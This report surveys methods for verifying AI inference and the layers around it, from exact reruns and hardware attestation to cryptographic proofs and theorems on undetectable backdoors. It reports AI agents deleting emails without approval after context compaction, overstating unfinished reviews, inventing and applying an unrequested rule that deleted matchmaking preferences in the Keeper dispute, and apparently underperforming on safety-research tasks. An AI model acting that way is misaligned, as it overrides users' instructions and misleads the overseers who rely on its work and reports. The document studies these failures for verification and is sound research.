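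### The cost of exact reruns

A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines used such kernels and got 1,000 identical replies. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, which some improvements reduced to 42.

The slowdown affects every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74%. But DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from the kernels it wrote for its V4 models, so much of the slowdown may come from unoptimised code.

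Both groups found faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then replay them in windows of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last match and continues from there. The server never had to go back for more than half of the requests. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone and fill empty places in later batches with padding, so the batch size never changes. Their system handled 15% to 324% more traffic than one with batch-invariant kernels.

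Outputs can also differ for reasons other than batch size. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the reproducible modes of two open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, by comparing the models' scores bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM matched in every test, but one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing the finished text in one go. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations tested had mismatches of every kind. Mismatches between the two methods complicate verification, because verifiers save time by processing in one go a reply that the provider had to generate token by token.

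Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that a provider can keep its fast kernels if it records enough about each run. The verifier needs to know:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the server used
- how the provider divided the model among its chips
- the version of every piece of software
- the batch size at each step

When these were fixed, unmodified servers gave identical results every time, except with some kernels for compressed models. Those kernels add numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish, and no one can reproduce that order from such a record.

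The verifier doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In a test on part of a small Qwen model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text.

Imitating a chip is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample. If a provider misreports a share p of its runs, the chance of catching at least one in k checks is

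1 − (1 − p)^k

If a provider alters 0.1% of runs, rerunning a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching at least one altered run. If the provider alters only one run in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for the sample would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and that imitating the chip would require at least ten times as many. Spot checks can therefore deter systematic cheating, but they are a poor defence against a single altered command.

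### Reruns that tolerate small differences

Most providers don't record their batch sizes, and a customer may want to compare hosts that use different chips. In both cases, a verifier has to decide how much difference between results to allow.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states, the lists of numbers a model holds just before it scores the possible next tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values and their positions, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the saved values. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding mostly disturbs small ones, such as those left over when two nearly equal numbers cancel.

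A computer stores each number as a set of digits and a power of two. TOPLOC rejects a reply if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have the wrong power of two, or if the digits of the others differ too much on average. The table shows how the first test separated unaltered runs from altered ones.

| Run | Numbers with the wrong power of two |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt on other chips or software | At most 28 |
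| Short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid talking about poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed alterations. They chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on new cases. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, and any threshold within it would have given the same result. They expect slight changes to a prompt or to a model's weights to be harder to detect. In preliminary tests, they could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic only by a small margin.

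TOPLOC also doesn't check which model chose the tokens. A provider can generate the reply with a cheap model and then run the expensive model over the finished text to produce the fingerprint. Processing existing text takes much less time than generating it, so the provider would still save money.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used it to train a model on strangers' computers. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking a batch can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the checks can be random, so the owners of the computers don't know which batches will be checked. If a batch fails, they lose their reward and pay a penalty.

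Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of tokens with a method called Token-DiFR. Above temperature zero, vLLM adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a number called the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. For each token in the reply, the verifier calculates

gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

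Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "Queens" and 12.29 for "New". The gap is 0 if the reply contains "Queens" and 0.02 if it contains "New", a difference that rounding could explain. A token with a total of 9.10 would have a gap of 3.21, which is much harder to explain. More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by measuring the same averages for honest runs on several hardware configurations. They scored detection on a scale where 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate of 1% or less.

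| Fault | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but not reliable for one model |

The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs differed more from one chip to another. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough for this model too.

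They also simulated a sampling fault loosely similar to Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025. For 1% of tokens, the server picked at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates, ignoring their relative scores. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. It missed the top-2 version in the Qwen model until the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

Any threshold depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. Hugging Face's software ran the Qwen model with the right weights, but its scores differed from vLLM's about as much as the scores from a server with an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's software out of the honest group. If they had included it, they would probably have had to accept the 8-bit cache too.

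For customers to test a model on randomly sampled outputs, providers would have to disclose the seed and their sampling method. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so a customer can test an open model without the provider's help. But a provider could run the right model for requests at temperature zero and a different one for other requests.

Two methods from 2026 address providers that handle audited requests differently from ordinary ones. In an older scheme called SVIP, the verifier asked for a fingerprint after receiving the reply, so the provider could serve customers with a cheaper model and produce the fingerprints with the advertised one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) prevents this by making the provider commit to data from inside the model when it serves the request. This adds 224 bytes per request and at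 most 2.1% overhead in batches of 32. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and, only after the reply arrives, demands a proof of how far the reply's scores are from those of the claimed model. The overhead is about 1%, because the provider proves only a few requests.

### Attestation by hardware

Whoever reruns a model needs its weights, which rules out customers of closed models. With attestation, the customer relies on a signed statement from the hardware instead:

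1. The server loads a program into an isolated part of the machine called an enclave.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement.
3. The program receives a request x, produces a reply r and calculates H(x, r), a hash of both.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with H(x, r).
5. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one for the published program, and recalculates H(x, r) from its own copies.

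If the operator had changed a line of the program, the measurement would differ. If someone had changed the reply afterwards, H(x, r) would no longer match.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a guardrail, software that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls and replies. A developer may claim to use a guardrail but skip it, and users can't inspect the agent because its prompts are private. The researchers put a public guardrail in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and loaded the private agent after the hardware had measured the guardrail. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, using GPT-5.1.

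| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety screening | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Reply in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact-checking | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Reply in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 34%. The enclave needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. To test the checks, they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the client's check detected every alteration.

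They warn against calling this a proof of safety. The guardrail they used for safety screening caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can study it and find ways past it. The measured program may also contain a flaw that lets the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

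The set-up has two further gaps. GPT-5.1 ran on outside servers, so the attestation covers the requests that the enclave sent but not the model that answered them. And when the agent provides an attestation in a chat, the hash covers the reply but not the question, so someone could pass off a genuine reply as the answer to a different question.

To attest the model, a provider would have to run it in protected hardware as well. Cai and colleagues consider this promising because it takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but customers can't adopt it without the provider's cooperation. Attestation also wouldn't detect a fault in the program, because it only verifies which program was loaded. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers could have produced valid attestations for software that dropped the most probable token.

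### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment C, a short code that fixes the model's weights w without disclosing them. For a prompt x and a result y, it then proves that it knows weights for which

C = commit(w) and y = f(w, x)

where f is the model's computation. The customer needs neither the weights nor any trust in the provider's hardware.

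The customer also doesn't have to repeat the computation, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The customer picks a random list of numbers, say v = (1, 2), multiplies it by B to get (17, 23), and multiplies that by A to get (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed result by v also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145. A wrong claim can pass by luck, but this becomes very unlikely if the customer draws v from a large enough range. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes about n² multiplications instead of the n³ of the usual method. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks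 and also hide the numbers.

*Sable* (2026) compares proving times by dividing each by the number of parameters (weights) and the number of tokens, and gives the results in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

| System | Model | Time per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model | 0.56 | Yes |

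FlashProve's figure counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. At Sable's rate, proving 1,000 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 15 to 24 seconds. Its lead over zkLLM comes partly from a faster chip and partly from not hiding the weights.

These figures also correct a widely repeated estimate. Ong and colleagues took a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, treated it as the cost of one token, and concluded that a 2,000-token reply would need 18 days. But the rate in the table gives

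13 billion × 2,048 tokens × 30.2 picoseconds ≈ 804 seconds

so the 803 seconds probably covered a text of about 2,000 tokens. A separate measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) put zkLLM at 388 seconds for a whole run of Llama 2 7B, and the customer's check at 2.36 seconds.

Proving is still much slower than running the model. A model performs about two operations per parameter per token, and Gond and colleagues measured up to 527 trillion operations per second on their chip. At that speed, running the model takes about 0.004 picoseconds per parameter per token, so FlashProve takes roughly 150 times as long. The real ratio is probably lower, because servers rarely reach full speed when they generate one token at a time.

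Other systems perform far worse. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 104 seconds on ordinary processors to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 526 seconds for a larger version. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and some of its proofs are only about 2 kilobytes. But proving one part of a layer took more than 128 gigabytes of memory, even when that part was smaller than it is in GPT-2.

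A provider can save time by proving only samples of the computation. In the lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along a path through the network. The customer checks them in 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and an alteration that affects few values can escape a single check. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aimed at commercial services, also samples the matrix multiplications. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the weights before anyone draws the random numbers for a check, so it can't adjust the weights to pass.

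A proof of exact computation also requires reproducible arithmetic. If the server adds numbers in a different order when it generates the customer's reply than in the proved computation, the two replies could differ. Sable's proofs cover every rounding step, while zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions.

Such a proof would have prevented Anthropic from presenting an answer from Fable 5 as the published model's output if hidden steering had changed it. But a proof shows only that the answer came from the committed model, so a provider that commits to a model with a backdoor can still produce valid proofs. Customers therefore also need evidence that independent testers examined the committed weights.

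### Checking each run of a compiler

Before using the faster, compiled version of a model, a developer wants to know that it computes the same thing as the original. Proving once that a large compiler is always correct is difficult, and each update can invalidate the proof. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each compilation instead, which they called *translation validation*. After every run, a separate program tries to prove that the compiled version gives the same result as the original for all inputs. If it can't, the developer rejects the compiled version. The compiler can be faulty or secret, because the developer only has to trust the checker.

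The PyTorch bug that AlignGuard found in a four-line program shows how this differs from testing. Call the first two numbers in a row p and q after the program has doubled them. The program swaps the copies in the larger table and adds the originals, so the results should be

Original: (q + p, p + q)

Compiled: (2q, 2p)

These are equal only when p = q. Differential testing finds the bug if someone runs a program that triggers it with different values for p and q. A checker that works with the symbols p and q covers all their values at once, but it may reject a correct compilation because it can't find a proof.

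Proving that two programs are equal is easier with real numbers than with floating-point numbers. In real arithmetic, a checker can use the ordinary laws of algebra to regroup both formulas until they match. The two sums at the beginning of this section are equal under those laws, although a computer gets totals that are 8 apart. A floating-point checker has to follow every rounding step. Four 32-bit inputs already have 2^128 possible combinations, and a model adds thousands of numbers at a time. The two versions would often turn out not to be equal, even when the optimisation is harmless.

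A proof with real numbers can therefore catch some faults but not others. It could have exposed the fault in Anthropic's top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results, but not the precision mismatch, because both calculations were the same in real arithmetic. The compiled models in which Chen and colleagues hid backdoors would have passed for the same reason. A checker could instead prove that no output changes by more than a small amount, but a small change could still reverse the order of two nearly tied outputs.

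Vosti, a server that Qin and colleagues built to give reproducible results, avoids the problem of rounding. Without calculating any sums, its checker proves that two runs of a kernel carry out the same operations, in the same order, on the same numbers, so the results must agree bit for bit however the chip rounds. A second proof covers the rest of the server, including its memory for earlier tokens. This proof took 64,952 lines for 14,043 lines of program, but a computer checks it in 53 seconds. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes, though it was slower than either server's default mode.

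This result is narrower than translation validation because it compares a program with itself under different loads, rather than with its compiled form, and assumes that the compiler and chip work correctly. A compiler fault that always had the same effect would go undetected. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that answered every request with zeros would also be perfectly reproducible.

### What each method would catch

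In the table's scenario, a router altered the tool call on its way back to the developer, and the checker starts from the developer's own prompt and the reply the developer received. None of these methods covers a change that the agent program makes after the check.

| Method | Wrong model | Altered prompt | Compiler fault | Altered tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Yes | Yes | Only with a compiler that lacks the fault | Yes |
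| TOPLOC | Yes, except close variants | Yes, except slight changes | Not if it affects only the choice of tokens | Probably, if the change is large |
| Token-DiFR | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the verifier's copy lacks the fault | Probably not, if averaged over thousands of tokens |
| Attestation | If it covers the weights | If it covers the prompt | No | If it covers the reply |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes | If it covers the faulty step | Yes |
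| Translation validation | No | No | Yes, apart from rounding | No |

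## Layers that are themselves learned models

Reruns, cryptographic proofs and translation validation all check a result against an exactly defined computation. A learned layer, such as a prompt rewriter, a summariser or a coding model, often has no exact definition to check against.

Suppose a user asks an image service for a cat on a chair, and a prompt rewriter turns this into a paragraph about a tabby, a wooden chair and afternoon light. The user neither requested these details nor ruled them out, and a black cat would be just as acceptable. Since there is no single correct rewrite to compare against, a checker has to decide whether the new prompt is still something the user could have meant.

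### What a summary leaves out

Developers call the summarising of a long history compaction. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why this can lose something important. If C is the summariser, there can be two different histories for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

For example, the user in one history asks the agent to delete old drafts, and the user in the other asks it to delete old drafts except those about taxes. If both summaries read "The user wants old drafts deleted", a model that sees only the summary can't distinguish the two requests. The summariser also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need.

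A longer summary reduces the problem but can't remove it. A record of 1,000 coin tosses can take 2^1000 forms, while a 500-bit summary can take only 2^500, so on average 2^500 different records share each summary.

*You don't need long context* (2026) also uses coin tosses as an example, and proposes that the agent program save every message and give the agent a tool for looking things up. This works well if the agent knows that something is missing. An agent that needs the 412th toss will search for it, but an agent whose summary omits the instruction "don't delete anything yet" has no reason to look for it.

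### Instructions lost during compaction

In February 2026, Meta's director of AI alignment described how an agent deleted emails despite being told to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue".

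The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they are not 100 fully independent trials. But the difference from before compaction is large. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Keeping an instruction therefore helps but does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

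Wang and colleagues then tested other summarisers and instructions. They wrote 15 constraints, such as limits on an agent's actions or rules for formatting replies, and inserted each into 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. A method that kept only the five most recent turns lost almost all of them, because the constraint was in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best configuration and 6.7% in its worst.

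The chat setting was probably harder than ordinary use. To make histories of 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an early instruction as out of date. They avoided this problem in another test, which used 126 constraints that people had written in real software reports on GitHub, each with the complete record of an agent working on that report. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

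In the tool-use setting, the best summarisers kept about 90% of constraints when the history had 10,000 tokens, but the share fell substantially as the history grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer history left less room for each detail. Marking a constraint as important raised one summariser's retention rate from 9.1% to 22.0% and another's from 24.4% to 38.3%.

A separate list of constraints worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint it found into the list, which the program then attached to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. A model also answered two-choice questions in which one answer respected the constraint. It chose that answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached.

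The model that compiles the list is also a learned layer, but a user can check a short list against their own messages more easily than they can check a summary of the whole session. The model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a restriction in a file that the agent opened.

### Documents altered by repeated editing

Many editing tasks have no single correct result, which makes mistakes hard to measure. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can undo. In one, the model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merged them back into one ledger in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the final ledger would contain the same information as the original.

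The study tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits. A program written for each field extracted the content and scored how much of it survived. The recipe program, for example, ignored a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but penalised a change from 200 g to 800 g.

The table gives the average score after 2, 10 and 20 edits. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

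| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost an average of about 25% of the content. Large losses in a few round trips accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many other round trips were nearly perfect. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one round trip in ten contains a large loss, a user who checks one at random will miss it 90% of the time.

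Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, which a user might notice from the document's length. The strongest models more often left an item in place but changed it.

The models did much better with computer code. In Python, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, but even the best model reached this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Scores fell as documents got longer, with GPT-5.4 scoring 91.4% at 1,000 tokens and 59.9% at 10,000. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points.

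Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later described the benchmark as a stress test. It noted that the agent program was simple and that commercial systems can add checks between steps. The newest models in the study also date from early 2026. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

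A round trip can also hide mistakes. A model that left the document unchanged would get a perfect score, so the researchers checked separately that the models had attempted the edits. If a model made a mistake in the first edit and happened to reverse it in the second, the score would not show the mistake. And most real tasks, such as shortening a report, can't be undone from the result alone.

### Edits and commands that fail without an error

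A coding model has to specify where in a file its edit belongs. Suppose it reads a file and generates an edit to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit is applied, another change adds a line at the top. The program that applies the edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

In *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026), Althoubi measured how often this happens, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, then moved or reindented the surrounding code to imitate changes made in the meantime.

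| How the edit identifies its target | Edits applied in the wrong place |
|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 0% |
| Standard diff, with surrounding lines | 0% |
| Approximate match to the old code | 2.3% |
| Function name | 12.7% |
| Line numbers | 99.1% |

The figure for line numbers applies after the code has moved by one line. Edits by function name went wrong even when nothing had moved, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the old code often failed when that code had changed, but they produced an error, so the agent could reread the file and retry. Approximate matching was much riskier when one edit had several parts, with 39% going to the wrong place.

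Requiring each quotation to match in only one place removes most of this risk. Althoubi built a program that also rejects quotations that are too short and makes no edit when it can't identify the target with confidence. In 8,320 trials, it silently applied one edit in the wrong place.

Althoubi's checker for shell commands tests whether a command has valid syntax, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the options test, because some programs accept options that the checker could not find in their help text. The other two tests had no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. That share would differ in real use, because Althoubi built the test set with equal numbers of four kinds of error.

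The checker does not judge intent. A command that deletes the wrong folder can have perfect syntax and valid options.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for these checks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents collections of files to review, including 100 files from a billing service. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of these (68%) they explicitly overstated what they had done.

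### The Keeper dispute

In late November 2026, Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to the company's software to ignore members' skin-tone preferences, and of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ.

According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, Kozloski published a code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as a co-author and marked skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski also published a test in which the software discarded a member's preference for light skin and blue eyes, but had not released the logs behind the IQ claim.

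Keeper's timeline draws on an engineer's Claude logs, Slack messages and code history. Freedom Bunker, a less established outlet, gives the most detailed version. On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked for every preference to stay unless it reduced accuracy. One of Claude's helper agents then excluded ethnicity by default, and another added skin tone to the exclusions. On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a review agent recommended leaving the decision to a person, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences. Keeper said that about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

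Whether this happened silently is disputed. One person Kozloski invited to examine the logs pointed out that Claude had told the engineer about the deletion and mentioned it in one line of the summary sent with the code. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule and that only an automated reviewer had read every line. If both accounts are accurate, the change went against the instructions, but Claude reported it.

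Kozloski began the audit by asking Google's Gemini 4 Neon to look for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", a leading request that suggested both a culprit and a motive. Neon also summarised the timeline, so readers saw the evidence through another learned model. The published code is stronger evidence because a programmer can check what it does without relying on Neon, but it can't show why Claude wrote it.

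Other users had asked Claude about the affair and posted its admissions of sabotage. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that a chatbot may apologise even when its original decision was justified, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*. Experiments in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) support this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a false accusation and damaged correct work in about 35% of runs. In one run, a user wrongly claimed that an approved exchange rate had changed from 0.92 to 0.88, and the agent changed the correct figure in the company's file.

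Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task, and said users can ask Claude to review and remove those rules. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* adds that, according to Arbus, Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research only during the first two days after Fable 5's release.

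Overcaution fits Keeper's timeline, in which later agents adopted a rule that an earlier agent had invented. But Arbus offered overcaution as a general explanation, and the published evidence does not establish a motive. Whatever the cause, comparing members' preferences before and after the code change would have revealed the loss.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence than an audit of one company's code. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

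### Why networks are hard to compare

A company that trusts one summariser may want to know whether a smaller, faster version always produces the same summaries. Testing a sample of inputs can miss rare differences, as the hidden backdoors in compiled models showed. Checking every input is difficult even for simple networks.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit calculates a number x and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off (it outputs 0) or on (it outputs x unchanged). For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to compare with another. But 100 units can have up to 2^100 combinations.

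Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that one can efficiently decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. For any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, the problem is coNP-complete. A single input with different outputs is enough to show that two networks differ, but no known efficient method can always establish that no such input exists. Such a method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

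*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that it is also coNP-complete to decide whether two networks' outputs always stay within a chosen distance of each other, so ignoring small differences does not make the problem easier.

These results concern the hardest cases. A compiled network is often easier to check because its steps correspond closely to the original's.

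### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that receives a network from someone else may have no trusted version to compare it with. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that examining the network may not reveal tampering either. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. Using a secret key, that company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Their proofs depend on what the bank can examine and on assumptions from cryptography and statistics.

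| What the bank can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard |
| All the weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The Sparse PCA problem is hard |

In the first case, no efficient test can find any input on which the altered model and the original differ without the key. In the other two, no efficient test can tell an altered model from an unaltered one.

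In those two cases, the dishonest trainer uses the correct training method and data, and changes only the random numbers that training starts with. A proof that the company followed the training method would therefore have to cover the random numbers too. The bank could supply them itself, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this work to deeper networks. Its construction requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. The key lets its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the network's output. Someone who examines the weights has almost no chance of detecting the backdoor, even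 with unlimited computing power. The proof needs cryptographic assumptions only to show that people without the key can't find such changes efficiently.

They also report a weakness in the 2022 method that relies on Continuous Learning With Errors. The backdoor is still hard to detect, but holding its key gives no advantage, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to the input than the key provides.

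*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models, using a cryptographic technique that disguises how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical. Under their stated assumptions, these theorems rule out an efficient test that could find every backdoor in the models they cover. They do not imply that a summariser or coding model in use today contains a backdoor.

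Proving or attesting which network ran would not show whether it did what the user meant. In the inbox experiment, a provider could have attached a valid cryptographic proof to all 75 summaries that omitted the user's instruction.

### Checking the output instead

Developers can avoid many of these problems by checking what a learned layer produces, without trusting the layer itself. Speculative decoding, the method of guessing tokens ahead mentioned earlier, works this way. A small, fast model makes the guesses, and a rule based on the large model's probabilities decides whether to accept each one. If p(x) is the small model's probability for token x and q(x) is the large model's, the server accepts x with probability

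min(1, q(x) / p(x))

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, q(x) − p(x)). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Large model's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of acceptance when proposed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Added as a replacement | 0 | 0.3 |
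| Final probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The server rejects half of the proposals for A, or 0.3 of all proposals. Only B is more probable under the large model than under the small one, so the server replaces every rejected proposal with B. The final probabilities exactly match the large model's.

This works for any number of tokens. The server proposes and accepts x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements add max(0, q(x) − p(x)), so the total probability of x is always q(x).

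A bad small model therefore slows generation but does not change the final probabilities. If it always proposed A, the server would accept 30% of its proposals and replace the other 70% with B. But the final probabilities are only correct if the server itself draws the proposals from the small model's reported probabilities. If the small model could report 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B but always send B, the server would always accept B, and A would never appear.

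Developers can check model-written code in a similar way if they have a slow but correct version. Suppose a function has to average two whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding down, and a coding model writes a faster version that stores every intermediate result in 8 bits. The model's code adds the numbers and halves the sum. For 200 and 100, the sum of 300 does not fit in 8 bits, so the computer keeps 300 − 256 = 44 and returns 22 instead of 150.

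Tests that use only numbers below 128 would all pass. An equivalence checker that tries all 65,536 pairs would find that 32,640 of them give the wrong answer. The developer can return one of those pairs to the model, which might then write

smaller + (larger − smaller) / 2

For 200 and 100, the formula gives 100 + 50 = 150, and it passes for every pair. The developer doesn't need to know how the model found it or whether the model's explanation is correct.

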